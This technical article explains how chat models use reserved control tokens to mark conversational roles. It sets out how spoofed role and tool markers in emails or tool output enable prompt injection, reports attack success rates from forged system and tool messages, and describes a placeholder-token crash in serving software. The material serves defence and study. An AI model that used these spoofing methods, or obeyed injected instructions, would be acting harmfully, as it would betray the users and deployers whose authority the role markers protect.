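# Reserved control tokens as boundaries between conversational roles in language models

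## Role markers, reserved tokens and what "unforgeable" means

A chat model is a language model trained to hold conversations. It receives standing instructions from whoever deploys it, messages from a user, its own earlier replies and, when working as an agent, the output of tools such as a web search or an email reader. All of this reaches the model as one long sequence, with no separate channel for material that it should read but not obey. Developers therefore place markers between the messages to show where each one begins and whose it is. Most current designs build these markers from reserved control tokens, which are symbols set aside for marking structure and which ordinary text should never produce.

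Agents depend heavily on these markers. An agent that mistakes a line on a web page for a request from its user may send money or hand over files.

### Tokens, roles and chat templates

Before a model processes text, a program called the tokenizer splits it into tokens, such as short words, parts of longer words and punctuation marks. The tokenizer looks up each token in the vocabulary, a fixed list that often has more than a hundred thousand entries, and passes on the entry's number, called the token id. The model has a learned vector (a long row of numbers) for each id and computes only with these vectors. It predicts the next token, and it writes text by repeating this step.

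Every language model, chat-trained or not, continues a sequence of tokens, according to *Chat templates*, a guide to Hugging Face's widely used software library for running models. An application keeps a conversation as a list of messages, each with content and a role that labels its source. "System" and "developer" messages hold directives from the people who run the service or built the application, "user" messages come from the person using it, "assistant" messages are the model's replies, and "tool" messages contain what a tool returned. A chat template is the set of rules that turns this list into one token sequence, with role markers to open and close each message.

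In 2023, OpenAI published a sample conversation in a format it named Chat Markup Language, or ChatML. In a shortened version, the system message is "Answer as concisely as possible", the user writes "How are you", and the assistant replies "I am doing well!" Each message consists of a start marker, the role name ("system", "user" or "assistant"), a line break, the text and an end marker. A line break separates each message from the next. The conversation contains six markers but only two reserved ids, one for the start marker and one for the end marker, and every other token is ordinary.

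When the application wants a reply, the software adds one more start marker and the word "assistant", then leaves the message open for the model to continue. According to Hugging Face, a model without this cue may continue the user's message instead of answering it. Formats vary between models. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B are built on the same base model, but Mistral's template marks the start and end of the user's messages, while Zephyr's has a marker for each speaker. Either model would perform drastically worse with the wrong markers.

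In ChatML, only the start and end markers are reserved. The role name after the start marker is an ordinary word, and in OpenAI's sample it is in the same plain string as the message. Many later formats also use ordinary words for role names. In the prompt format of Meta's *Llama 3.1*, two reserved header tokens enclose the role name, which is "system", "user", "assistant" or "ipython" (Meta's name for tool output). OpenAI (2024) gave an example message with the plain word "assistant" after a reserved start token, and specified that the application, never the model, sets the role. GLM-4.5, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, instead has a separate reserved token for each role, so a single id marks the start of a system message.

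In a ChatML-style format, the word "user" in a genuine header can have the same token id as the word "user" in a web page. It marks a role only because it directly follows a reserved token, so the model has to combine two tokens to identify who is speaking. In GLM-4.5's format, a single token marks both the boundary and the role.

A marker's characters are also distinct from its reserved id. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. Qwen3's start marker has twelve characters, which the tokenizer can turn into one reserved id (the reserved encoding) or six ordinary tokens (the split encoding). Both decode to identical text, so it is impossible to tell from a text-only log which one the model received.

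### Prompt injection

Untrusted text is any text whose author should not control role boundaries, including user input, web pages and tool output. Prompt injection is untrusted text that gets a model to follow instructions its source has no authority to give. In the direct form, the user types the instruction, for example to override a developer's rules. In the indirect form, the attacker plants the instruction in something that an agent will later fetch through a tool. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman et al., 2026) gives the example of an email in which the attacker tells the agent reading the inbox to wire money to a given bank account.

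Developers train models to rank roles by authority, so that an application developer's instruction overrides a user's, and a user's overrides anything in a tool result. This ranking, usually called the instruction hierarchy, is supposed to make the model ignore instructions in an email that a tool returns.

The ranking also gives the attacker a reason to lie about the source. If the text in the email passes for a new message from the user, a model that follows the ranking will obey it. The obvious way to attempt this is to copy a role marker into the email. The copy is a spoofed role marker whichever token ids it ends up with. Edelman and colleagues call the broader practice of faking the source "role spoofing" and separate it from attacks that try to get a model to ignore the hierarchy, for instance with an invented scenario. Attacks of the second kind don't need a marker, so changing how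 markers are handled won't stop them.

### The ChatML document

OpenAI released its programming interface for ChatGPT on 1 March 2023 (Willison 2023, *A simple Python wrapper for the ChatGPT API*). Programmers now sent a list of messages instead of a block of text. In a passage of the announcement that Keshwani reproduces, OpenAI said that the model still received a sequence of tokens, in the new ChatML format.

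A short companion document described that format, but it is no longer in OpenAI's Python code repository. On the company's developer forum, hanchung.lee remarked that the file had disappeared after version 1.0 and was told that OpenAI had no current plans to republish it. The text survives in copies, including *openai's chat markup language*, which the GitHub user edwardzjl (2023) saved that December.

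OpenAI showed the same conversation in two forms. In the first, each marker is a separate object labelled as a token, and the text between markers is a plain string. In the second, the whole conversation is one string with the markers typed into it. OpenAI called the second form the "unsafe raw string" format and warned that it "inherently allows injections from user input containing special-token syntax, similar to SQL injections".

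Programs use SQL to send commands to databases. If a website pastes a visitor's input directly into a command, the visitor can add other commands by typing SQL syntax. The raw string has the same weakness. Once the application has joined the text into one string, there is no record of who wrote which characters, and a tokenizer that looks for marker text will treat an attacker's copy the same as the genuine one. The list form keeps that record, because a marker typed by a user remains ordinary text within its string.

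The problem continued after the warning. In August 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was still complaining that tokenizers recognised special tokens inside input strings, and he too compared this to SQL injection. *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens* (Willison, 2024) reports his remarks.

OpenAI also wrote that ChatML, by making the source of each piece of text explicit, "gives an opportunity to mitigate and eventually solve injections". A model reading this format, it reasoned, could distinguish the developer's instructions from the user's, and both from those in "its own input". OpenAI claimed only an opportunity, but its reasoning moves quickly from a format that states the source of text, to a model that can tell the source, to an end of injections. The first is a property of the encoding, while the other two depend on what the model has learned.

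The comparison with databases hides that gap. A well-built database receives the command and the visitor's data separately, and its code guarantees that the data will never run as a command. A language model has no such guarantee. Even when an application uses the list form correctly, the markers and the attacker's email pass through the same network, and training alone determines how the network responds to a reserved id.

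In *Delimiters won't save you from prompt injection*, Willison criticized OpenAI material that recommended using delimiters to separate user input from instructions. He argued that both become part of one sequence of integers, and that an attacker has effectively unlimited ways to choose tokens that subvert the original prompt. Reserved tokens partly address this by putting a few integers out of the attacker's reach, which typed delimiters cannot do, but the attacker can still use the rest of the vocabulary.

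### Three claims in one word

Calling a role marker unforgeable can mean three things, which an example helps distinguish. Suppose an agent opens an email containing a copy of the user's role marker, followed by a request to forward the whole inbox to a stranger.

The encoding guarantee is the claim that no untrusted text can become a reserved id. If it holds, the copied marker in the email reaches the model as a handful of ordinary tokens. *Nameless Tokenization* (2026), a proposal for a tokenizer with this property, has an exact statement of it:

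E(t) ∩ C = ∅ for every text t

E is the encoder that handles message content, E(t) is the set of ids it produces from the text t, and C is the set of reserved control ids. E cannot produce a reserved id, so E(t) and C share no members, whatever text an attacker writes. Unlike most claims about language models, this can be proved without listing every possible string.

The proof is narrow, however. It does not cover a caller who supplies token ids directly, and it does not weaken an injection written in plain language. It also depends on how the server's tokenizer treats marker text, so the same model can have the guarantee on one server and lack it on another. Edelman and colleagues say that in modern templates, reserved tokens can never appear inside message content. But Zhan and colleagues tested version 0.11.0 of vLLM, a common program for serving open models, and found that marker text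 inside user messages and tool results did reach the model as the reserved id. Edelman and colleagues are describing the intended design, which a given server may not implement.

Role attribution is the model's internal identification of which role a passage came from. When people call a marker unforgeable in this second sense, they mean that the model will identify the role correctly, so it will treat the entire email, including the copied marker, as tool output. If the encoding guarantee holds, a model reading a ChatML-style format can always do this by finding the most recent reserved token that opened a message and reading the role name directly after it. Edelman and colleagues show that a two-layer transformer can carry out this rule.

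Training cannot make a model attribute messages correctly without the encoding guarantee, because two different histories can produce the same token sequence. A user might send a second message asking the agent to forward the inbox. Or an attacker might write the same words in an email, with markers that close the tool result and open a user message, and the server might convert those markers into reserved ids. If the attacker copies the format carefully, the two token sequences are identical. A model whose only input is the token sequence must give the same answer in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them.

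The guarantee ensures that the information needed to attribute text to a role is present in the sequence, but the model may still rely on something else, such as whether a passage sounds like a user. In tests by Edelman and colleagues, the spoofed markers always arrived in the split encoding, so the attacker never obtained a reserved id. Every model they tested still accepted some forged messages as coming from the user.

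Behavioural separation means that the model gives each passage only the authority of its true role. This is the claim that matters to the inbox's owner. The agent may summarise the email and mention that it contains an odd request, but it does not forward anything. Behavioural separation depends on attribution, because a model that mistakes a passage's role can apply the ranking of roles correctly only by luck.

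This kind of luck can make test results misleading. A model may refuse a dangerous request in an email only because it would refuse the same request from anyone. Edelman and colleagues therefore also measure how often a model carries out each task when the real user asks for it, and compare that with the attack success rate (the share of test cases in which the model follows the injected instructions). Without this baseline, a low attack success rate is weak evidence of separation.

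A model can also correctly identify a sentence as coming from a web page and still follow it, if it was trained to follow instructions but not to distinguish whose instructions to follow. Edelman and colleagues describe early chat models in roughly these terms. OpenAI acknowledged a similar problem in the ChatML document, where it advised developers whose system message had no effect to try putting the instructions in a user message. It explained that it had trained its models on only a few system messages, and that they paid much more attention to user examples. The system message had a genuine marker, but the model still gave it less weight than its role was meant to have.

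## How tokenizers handle marker text in untrusted input

Before a tokenizer splits ordinary text, it usually searches the input for the strings of its reserved tokens. A role marker copied into an email becomes a reserved id only if the software runs this search over the email, and libraries differ on whether they do so by default.

### From characters to token ids

The tokenizer's matcher has a list of strings, each with its own id, and cuts the text wherever one of them occurs. In MindSpore's *Source code for mindformers.models.tokenization_utils*, part of a machine-learning framework from Huawei, the matcher is a trie, a tree that stores the strings character by character so that one pass over the text can look for all of them. The tokenizer converts each match directly to its id. According to Hugging Face's *Input sequences*, special tokens "will never be processed by the model", where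 "model" means the splitting algorithm, not the language model.

Text between the matches goes through several more steps, which docs.rs' *Module tokenizer* lists for Hugging Face's tokenizer library. A normaliser makes equivalent text uniform, for example by storing an accented letter as one character instead of a letter plus a separate accent. A pre-tokeniser then cuts the text into chunks of roughly one word each. In an example from Hugging Face's *Tokenization in Transformers v5*, "hello world" becomes "hello" and " world", with the space attached to the second word.

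Most current chat models then use byte-pair encoding (BPE). In the common byte-level form, each chunk starts as a sequence of single bytes. BPE repeatedly joins the neighbouring pair that ranks highest on an ordered list of merges, and stops when no pair in the chunk is on the list. Developers compile this list by counting which pairs of neighbouring pieces are most common in a large body of text.

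For example, a tokenizer might have four merges: s + t, a + r, ar + t, and st + art. The word "start" begins as five pieces, which the merges turn into st-a-r-t, then st-ar-t, then st-art, and finally the single token "start". Without the fourth merge, the word would remain two tokens. Merges cannot join pieces from different chunks.

Each remaining piece has an id. In Hugging Face's example, the two pieces become 9906 and 1917. A post-processor can then add reserved ids, here 1 for the start of the text and 2 for the end.

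Because of these steps, Qwen3's start marker (the characters im_start between vertical bars and angle brackets) can be encoded in two ways. With the matcher on, the tokenizer finds the whole marker and outputs its reserved id, skipping the later steps. With the matcher off, the tokenizer processes the marker like any other text and ends up with six tokens, because no merge produces the whole marker. In Qwen3-8B, the marker's id comes after those of the 151,643 ordinary tokens, and only the matcher can output it.

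Zhan and colleagues counted 90 ways to split a twelve-character marker into tokens from Qwen3-8B's ordinary vocabulary, although BPE always produces the same one.

Willison printed both encodings of the assistant marker, `<|assistant|>`, for Microsoft's small model Phi-3-mini. By default, the tokenizer returned the single id 32001. With special-token matching turned off, it returned 529, 29989, 465, 22137, 29989 and 29958, where 29989 is the vertical bar. Both encodings decode to the same text because the tokenizer looks up the characters for each id and joins them.

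### Four ways to treat a copied marker

Suppose a programmer debugging a chat application pastes a line of its log into a chatbot and asks what the start marker in it is for. Her message contains the same marker characters that an attacker would plant in an email, and the tokenizer has no way to distinguish them by purpose. Developers can have the software parse the marker, reject the message, delete the marker, or encode it as ordinary text.

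If the tokenizer parses the marker as a control token, the model receives the start of a new message in the middle of the programmer's question, with the rest of her question where a role name should be. It may then give a strange answer. An attacker can deliberately use the same characters to create a real message boundary.

Rejecting input that contains marker text keeps the reserved id out, but the programmer gets an error instead of an answer. This is more serious for agents, because they read pages their users did not write. If one marker in a tool result stops the task, anyone who can edit a page the agent reads can stop it.

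If the software deletes the marker from the programmer's question, the model cannot explain it because it never received it. Deletion can also damage source code or documentation about chat formats without warning. Zhan and colleagues point out that the filter in StruQ, a training-based defence, maps a marker and an empty string to the same output, so the original text cannot be recovered.

Deleting role markers in a single pass can even create a new marker. Suppose a filter deletes the word "cat" in one left-to-right scan. Given "cacatt", it removes the inner "cat", and the remaining letters join to form another "cat", which survives because the filter has already passed that point.

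A filter that deletes markers can repeat its scan until it finds none. This always ends because every deletion shortens the text. The final scan must look for every marker, because if the filter finishes with one marker before starting on another, a later deletion can put the earlier one back together. The filter must also run on the exact text that the matcher will receive. If the application joins two fields after filtering them, the end of one and the start of the next can form a marker. Trimming or normalising the text after filtering can also create one.

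Encoding the marker as ordinary text preserves the programmer's question, so the model can explain what the marker is for. It also preserves the attacker's text, which a model may still treat as a boundary. However, the attack was much weaker without the reserved id on three of the four model families that Zhan and colleagues tested. Unlike rejection or deletion, this policy provides the encoding guarantee without losing any text.

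### Defaults in widely used libraries

In the August 2024 post that Willison quotes, Karpathy accepted that parsing special tokens in input looked convenient but wrote that it leads to "footguns at best and LLM security vulnerabilities at worst". (A footgun is a feature that makes it easy for programmers to damage their own software.) The criticism applies to some libraries more than others.

OpenAI's tokenizer library, tiktoken, rejects marker text by default. Its encode function converts strings in the set allowed_special to reserved ids and raises an error for strings in the set disallowed_special. By default, allowed_special is empty and disallowed_special contains every special token. The function encodes strings in neither set as ordinary text, so a programmer can have all marker text encoded this way by passing an empty disallowed_special and leaving allowed_special empty. The function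 encode_ordinary does the same and is slightly faster.

The error message explains how to allow the token, exempt it from the check, or switch off the check for all tokens. Any of these removes the error, but allowing the token turns untrusted marker text into a reserved id, which the check is meant to prevent. A programmer who only wants the program to run again can easily allow the token by mistake.

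The library's developers appear to have made a related mistake. A version of tiktoken's function for numerical arrays searches for disallowed strings, as the normal function does, but then encodes the text with every special token allowed. A programmer who turned off the check to have marker strings encoded as ordinary text would have received reserved ids for them instead. The changelog in openSUSE's *File tiktoken-0.12.0.obscpio of Package python-tiktoken* lists a fix to this function's handling of special tokens in version 0.11.0, presumably for this fault.

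Karpathy's description exactly matches how Hugging Face's *Tokenizer* behaves by default. The setting `split_special_tokens` is off, so the matcher turns marker text into reserved ids. The documentation gives the example of `<s>`, which some models use to mark the start of text. The marker is one token when the setting is off and three (`<`, `s` and `>`) when it is on. Hugging Face introduced the setting in August 2023, in version 4.32.0 of its library. Willison had been confused by the problem for most of a year and learned of the setting only from Karpathy's post.

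The split_special_tokens setting splits only tokens that the tokenizer's configuration declares special. The matcher still finds other added tokens when the setting is on. In Qwen3-8B, these include the markers around tool calls, tool results, and the model's reasoning. The library's add_tokens function adds tokens as non-special by default. According to the documentation, the special flag "mostly changes the normalization behavior", which gives developers little reason to treat it as a security decision.

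If an application joins all messages and markers into one string and encodes it with the setting on, the tokenizer also splits the genuine special markers, and the model no longer receives the format it learned. With the setting off, copies of the markers in untrusted text become reserved ids. Willison suggested that the library's apply_chat_template method should handle this correctly, but he wanted confirmation. Any method that first produces a single string has the same weakness as ChatML's raw string format.

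llama.cpp, which many people use to run models on their own computers, has a similar default in one of its interfaces. A 2025 code change, *server : add parse_special option to /tokenize endpoint*, added the option parse_special to the part of the server that converts text to ids on request. By default the option is true and the server parses special tokens. If the caller sets it to false, the server treats them as plain text. The lower-level function described in docs.rs' *Function llama_cpp_sys::llama_tokenize* has no default, so the caller has to choose each time.

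Turning off every entry in the matcher can have side effects, because some tokenizers have added tokens that have nothing to do with roles. OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has tokens for runs of several spaces. When llama.cpp's developers tested a sentence with extra spaces, switching off special parsing also stopped the tokenizer from finding these tokens, and llama.cpp gave the word "world" a different id. The developers considered this a bug.

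llama.cpp's *llama : fix pre-tokenization of non-special added tokens* makes the tokenizer match non-special added tokens first. It also changes the script that converts models to llama.cpp's file format so that it identifies added tokens that are really control tokens. Whether parse_special can split a tool marker therefore depends on the label the marker received during conversion. Users had to reconvert existing model files to get the new labels.

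**mistral-common.** The first tokenizer from the French company Mistral AI treated instruction markers as ordinary text, written as the letters INST in square brackets, with a slash added in the closing marker. It might encode each marker as three tokens, and a user who typed the same characters produced the same tokens. According to Mistral AI's *Control Tokens*, every later version uses control tokens that exist only as ids, so the text encoder never handles a string for them.

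To build a prompt, the software starts with the id for the beginning of the text and the id that opens a user message. It then encodes the user's words separately, adds the id that closes the message, and so on. If the user types something that looks like a marker, the encoder treats it as part of the message. Mistral's library, mistral-common, has a setting named special_token_policy, but it doesn't protect input because it controls what happens to special tokens during decoding, when ids are turned back into text.

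OpenAI's renderer for Harmony, the message format of its open gpt-oss models, also encodes markers and text separately. An application gives it a list of message objects and gets back token ids. In version 0.0.3, *encoding.rs* has one helper function for markers and another for text. The marker helper encodes the marker with special tokens on and raises an error unless the result is exactly one id. The text helper uses encode_ordinary, which treats special tokens as ordinary text.

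| Software | What controls the encoding | Result for marker text by default |
|---|---|---|
| tiktoken, encode function | allowed_special is empty; disallowed_special covers all special tokens | Error |
| Hugging Face tokenizers | split_special_tokens is off | Reserved id |
| llama.cpp, tokenizing endpoint | parse_special is on | Reserved id |
| mistral-common | Control ids stay separate from text | Ordinary tokens, by design |
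| Harmony 0.0.3, text helper | The helper calls encode_ordinary | Ordinary tokens |

Some serving software now builds prompts the way Mistral and Harmony do. Inkling, for example, has no text template, so vLLM's renderer for the model converts each message directly to token ids, using one function for special tokens and another for text. This keeps markers distinct from content. But if the text function still matched marker strings in its input, a marker copied into a message would become a reserved id.

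### When the encoding guarantee is exact

Consider a prompt with a trusted beginning p, an untrusted passage u and a trusted ending s. Let F be the full tokenizer and E a copy of it without the matcher. The safe construction is

F(p) + E(u) + F(s)

where the plus signs join lists of token ids. F can turn the template's own markers into reserved ids, and E handles only text that should never contain any.

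Untrusted text is guaranteed not to produce a reserved control id if the software encodes each untrusted passage separately, does not search it for control-token strings, and has no merge that can yield a reserved id. Without that search, the encoder can produce only the ids of single bytes and of pieces that merges create. If none of these ids is reserved, no text can produce a reserved id.

The post-processor can also add reserved ids when the text contains no markers. In Hugging Face's library, the add_special_tokens setting controls this and is on by default. A program that encodes an email separately should switch it off, or the tokenizer may place a start-of-text id in the middle of the conversation.

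Zhan and colleagues describe an implementation they call the source-aware encoder. It first divides the prompt into trusted and untrusted passages. It encodes the trusted passages normally and the untrusted ones with a copy of the tokenizer that lacks the matcher's entries but keeps the pre-tokenizer and merges. It then joins the resulting ids and sends them to the model, which needs no new training.

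On every configuration the researchers served, the encoder produced no reserved id from untrusted text, and decoding returned exactly the original bytes. The encoder also splits added tokens that the configuration does not declare special, including Qwen3's tool markers.

The encoder relies on the application to identify untrusted passages. If an agent framework pastes a web page into a user's message and labels the result as trusted, the tokenizer cannot identify the page as untrusted. The software must also pass on the token ids rather than text. If another program decodes the ids to text and encodes the full prompt again with the matcher on, the copied markers become reserved ids. The same can happen when an application stores a conversation as one string and encodes it again for the next turn.

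Encoding passages separately can slightly change the tokens at their edges, because BPE cannot merge characters across the boundary. Zhan and colleagues measured this on 120 cases for each of two models. For prompts without split markers, Qwen3-8B's sequence grew by at most one token and Llama-3.1-8B's did not grow.

In tests on Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1 and GLM-4.5, the source-aware encoder changed no tokens in ordinary tool output. The tests covered 545 outputs from AgentDojo, a benchmark that includes banking, messaging and travel tasks, and 17 tool responses from InjecAgent, another agent benchmark. When text quotes a marker, as a page of documentation about chat templates might, the encoder splits the marker into ordinary tokens and changes nothing else.

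An agent also attempted 57 AgentDojo user tasks three times each, with no attack present. It completed 69.0% of them with the encoder and 64.9% without it. The difference was not statistically significant, and the test could reliably detect only a gap of about 14 points or more. The results show no sign that the encoder causes a large drop in task completion, but the test could have missed a small one.

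### Two alternatives that fail silently

A developer might try to get the same result by turning on `split_special_tokens` for untrusted passages. The option splits only those added tokens that the configuration declares special, and it leaves the rest whole without raising an error. With Qwen3, it would split a copied start marker, but a copied tool-result marker would still become a single id. Many deployed configurations have tool-protocol tokens that are not declared special, so testing only role markers can give false confidence.

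Another method, calling the BPE component directly, avoids the matcher but also skips the normaliser and the pre-tokeniser. In Hugging Face's byte-level tokenizers, the pre-tokeniser replaces each byte with a printable stand-in character, and the BPE component needs these characters as input. Zhan and colleagues found that, without these steps, the BPE component dropped leading spaces, discarded accents stored as separate characters, and returned an empty list for emoji.

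Testing only the role markers will also miss this problem, because they usually consist of plain letters and punctuation, which BPE can process without the earlier steps. The developer will see ordinary tokens and may conclude that the method works, while the model receives damaged versions of users' messages.

### When reserved ids are inside the base vocabulary

Removing the matcher is enough when the reserved ids come after the ordinary vocabulary, because merges cannot produce them. But in Kimi-K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, five tool-protocol ids are inside the base vocabulary, so removing the matcher does not rule them out.

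Zhan and colleagues use a constrained encoder for this model. It represents a text as a network with a point before each byte and one after the last. Each vocabulary entry that matches a stretch of the text links the points at either end of that stretch, so every route from the first point to the last is one way to encode the text. The encoder deletes all links with reserved ids and takes the shortest remaining route.

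For example, suppose the text is "abc" and the vocabulary contains a, b, c, ab and abc, with abc reserved. The full network has a direct link for abc, a two-step route through ab and c, and a three-step route through the single letters. With the direct link removed, the encoder chooses ab and c. A route always exists because a byte-level vocabulary includes all 256 bytes, so the encoder can encode any text one byte at a time. On Kimi-K2, this method excluded all five ids, and decoding still returned the original bytes exactly.

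The shortest route is not always the one BPE produces, because BPE applies a list of merges and does not minimise the number of tokens. The constrained encoder could therefore give some harmless text an encoding that was rare in the model's training data. An application could limit this by first running normal BPE without the matcher, then using the constrained encoder only for passages whose output contains a reserved id.

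## Where serving software breaks the encoding guarantee

An encoder can keep reserved ids out of untrusted text only if its input identifies which text is untrusted. The server, the program that runs the model and answers requests, receives this information in the list of messages, but many servers discard it before the tokenizer runs.

### One string for the whole conversation

A typical server first passes the messages to the chat template, which joins them into one string, with the markers written as text between them. Model developers distribute the template as a text file with the model, so the same server code can support many models. The server then tokenizes the string with the matcher on, because the genuine markers have to become reserved ids.

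This is how a faked request in an email can produce the same token sequence as a real one from the user. Call the list of messages with the fake A and the list with the real request B, and let R be the function that renders a list as a string. If the attacker copies the format exactly, then

R(A) = R(B)

and any tokenizer T must give T(R(A)) = T(R(B)). No tokenizer setting can separate the two conversations, because the server has already made them identical.

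Web developers solve a similar problem by escaping, which replaces a less-than sign with a code that the browser turns back into the sign for display. Tokenizers generally have no step that undoes such a code, so a server that disguises marker text in the string also changes what the model reads. Zhan and colleagues conclude that the defence belongs at the tokenizer call, not in the string.

The researchers tested six chat and tool markers on vLLM 0.11.0, and the server turned all six into reserved ids. They tested only one version of one server, and later releases may behave differently. vLLM also accepts prompts as token ids, which is how they ran their experiments. An operator can therefore put a safe encoder in front of vLLM without modifying vLLM, but must then also render the template.

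### Tool markers that the standard option misses

An operator might instead turn on Hugging Face's `split_special_tokens` option for untrusted passages, although it splits only tokens that the model's configuration declares special. To find out how much this leaves exposed, Zhan and colleagues audited the 400 most-downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face that had a chat template and a tokenizer that loaded without custom code. Many share a tokenizer setup, so the 400 models had only 67 distinct configurations.

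The researchers encoded the string of every added token with the option off and then on. If both runs gave the same single id, the option had no effect on that token. To check whether an attacker could place the id, they rendered one prompt with the string inside a message and another without it, and counted the token only if its id appeared in the first prompt but not the second. The count is a lower bound because this rule excludes tokens that the template itself writes into the prompt, even though an attacker's extra copy would still add a false boundary.

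In 33 of the 67 configurations, covering 255 of the 400 models, the option left at least one tool-protocol token intact. These configurations each left between 1 and 19 of the tokens intact, with a median of 4. The researchers counted the markers around a model's reasoning, tool calls and tool results as tool-protocol tokens. In four models, the option also left a role marker intact.

The option misses 13 tool-protocol tokens in DeepSeek-V3.1, 10 in GLM-4.5, 6 each in Qwen3 and ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, and none in Llama-3.1 or gpt-oss. An operator who tests the option on Llama and then switches to Qwen3 could lose part of the protection without changing any setting.

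Zhan and colleagues then built an attack from these tokens alone. They tested it on InjecAgent cases in which a tool response contains an instruction to call a harmful tool. The attack closed the tool response and opened a fake second one. For comparison, they ran their usual attack, a forged system message, on the same cases.

Each gap in the table is the attack success rate with reserved ids minus the rate with the markers split. The researchers gave both versions the same number of tokens, so the extra tokens from splitting cannot explain the difference. The last column compares the two attacks with all reserved ids in place. All figures are in percentage points.

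| Model | Gap for the forged system message | Gap for the forged tool result | Success of the tool attack relative to the system attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.4 | 11.7 | −25.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 17.7 | 19.9 | −18.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | 60.2 | 15.7 | −50.7 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 58.8 | 9.4 | −45.2 |

Reserved ids raised the success rate of the forged tool result by 9.4 to 19.9 points. An operator who relies on the option leaves the attacker with this advantage. The effect was stable on Qwen3-8B, where two further samples of cases gave gaps of 9.7 and 10.3 points.

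On every model, the forged tool result was still a much weaker attack than the forged system message. This is probably because a second tool result has no more authority than the first, whereas a system message outranks both. An operator who can't fix all the markers at once should start with the role markers.

*Token Injection*, presented by Ding, Xu and colleagues at the security conference Black Hat Europe in 2025, estimates that the share of open models with the option turned on is roughly zero. It also reports that serving frameworks would not start with the option on. A likely reason is that the option also splits the genuine markers in the rendered string, including some that the server needs to find. If that estimate is right, the audit describes what would remain exposed after operators turned the option on, which hardly any have done.

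### Placeholder text that crashes servers

Models that accept pictures or video have another kind of reserved token, a placeholder that marks where in the prompt the visual data belongs. When a user attaches a picture, the server puts a placeholder in the prompt, computes a set of vectors from the picture and inserts them there.

Ding and colleagues showed that a user could type the text of a placeholder without attaching anything. In vLLM, the typed text became a reserved id. The server then counted the placeholders and looked up the dimensions of one attachment for each. With one placeholder and no attachment, it tried to read the first entry of an empty list. Nothing caught the resulting error, so the engine stopped and everyone using it, possibly hundreds of people, lost access.

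Other servers failed in different ways. In NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, one request corrupted the server's internal state and a second crashed the GPU process. Ollama, a program for running models locally, crashed after reading memory outside the permitted range. According to the abstract of the Black Hat talk *Token Injection* (2025), the attack needs no login and also affected SGLang, MLX and Hugging Face's TGI.

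The attack behind these crashes works only if typed text becomes a placeholder id, so the encoding guarantee must have failed on all six frameworks, at least for these tokens. Zhan and colleagues had checked only vLLM.

A model that receives a spoofed role marker may still refuse the attacker's request. Here, ordinary code fails before the model generates any text, so safety training cannot help. But the bug is easier to fix than a model's behaviour, because a programmer can add a check that every placeholder has an attachment.

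The researchers reported the problem to developers and cloud providers in July and August 2025. In the talk, they listed vLLM, Google, NVIDIA and Microsoft as having fixed it. They had received no response about SGLang, TensorRT-LLM, TGI or Ollama. MLX's developers did not consider it a vulnerability. Meta classed it as a self-inflicted denial of service, presumably because the attacker disrupted only their own session.

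Ding and colleagues also built a fuzzer, a program that sends large numbers of unusual inputs, to search for ways to read or alter other users' conversations. They found none, but they ran the fuzzer without access to the servers' internals and said that the question needed deeper research.

### How vulnerability catalogues classify the flaw

In May 2026, the vLLM crash received an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. GCVE's *CVE-2026-44222* (2026) lists versions from 0.6.1 up to, but not including, 0.20.0 as affected. That range includes the version on which Zhan and colleagues tested role markers. The developers' advisory, which GCVE's *GHSA-HPV8-X276-M59F* (2026) reproduces, reports the crash on version 0.10.0 with the vision model Qwen2.5-VL.

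The dates do not fit the earlier account that vLLM had fixed the problem by the end of 2025. The CVE entry is later and more specific, so operators running versions older than 0.20.0 should assume that the attack can still crash their servers. Corgea's *vLLM Vulnerable to Remote DoS via Special-Token Placeholders* credits Ding and Xu with the discovery and warns that some deployments run at reduced capacity until someone manually restarts the failed process. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation when it assessed the flaw on 13 May 2026.

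GitHub rated the flaw's severity 6.5 out of 10, assuming that an attacker needs basic access. The US standards institute NIST rated it 7.5, assuming that no access is needed. Both rated the effect on availability as high and found no effect on the confidentiality or integrity of data.

CWE, a separate catalogue run by the non-profit MITRE, lists general types of weakness. The vLLM crash is classified as "Improper Validation of Array Index", which describes the line of code that failed. Fixing that line stops this crash, but typed text could still become a reserved id and cause trouble elsewhere. The same encoding flaw also lets a spoofed role marker through, which a developer who reads only about an array index is unlikely to realise.

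A December 2025 proposal would create a separate weakness class for unneutralised special tokens, but version 4.20 of CWE, released in April 2026, had no such class. MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* lists four AI-specific weaknesses in that version, and the closest is prompt injection. Its definition covers prompts built in a way that keeps the model from distinguishing user input from the developer's directives. That fits a spoofed role marker reasonably well, but not a crash that doesn't involve the model.

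MITRE has a reason for leaving things as they are. In a note on the same list, it says that many reported AI vulnerabilities come from weaknesses common to all kinds of software, and that the distinction between control and data may be less deep than the AI community believes. The array index is a fair example, since an unchecked index can crash any program. But a catalogue should also help developers find the cause of a problem, and here two quite different failures have the same cause.

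According to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), version 5.0 added 16 weaknesses in October 2026. MITRE's change record lists no new member in the AI-specific group. MITRE may still have accepted the proposal, because a class for special tokens could also belong with the general weaknesses for unneutralised input.

### Markers in the model's own output

The encoding guarantee applies to the model's input and does not restrict its output. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every id in the vocabulary, including the reserved ones. Chat software relies on this to detect the end of a reply. When the model generates the end-of-turn id, the server matches it against a short list of stop ids, ends generation, and returns the text, usually without the marker.

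Models learn to use reserved control tokens during chat training. Qwen3-8B's base model has the same chat template and reserved ids as the chat version, but has not had this training. When Zhan and colleagues compared base and chat models, they could not score the base models' replies, because these models do not generate an end-of-turn token and continue until they reach the length limit.

A model can safely write about markers because the server compares token ids. If a programmer asks what the end marker in her log is for, the model can spell out the marker in ordinary tokens and keep explaining. If the server searched the output for the marker's text instead, it would cut the answer off there.

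The pipeline described above creates a danger at the next message, though this is an inference and not a reported attack. Many chat interfaces keep no memory between requests, so the application resends the whole conversation each time, with the model's earlier reply as plain text. The server renders it all into one string and tokenizes it with the matcher on. The marker that the model spelled out in several ordinary tokens then becomes a single reserved id in the middle of its reply. Zhan and colleagues note that the same would happen to the split markers in their test prompts if the rendered string were tokenized in one piece.

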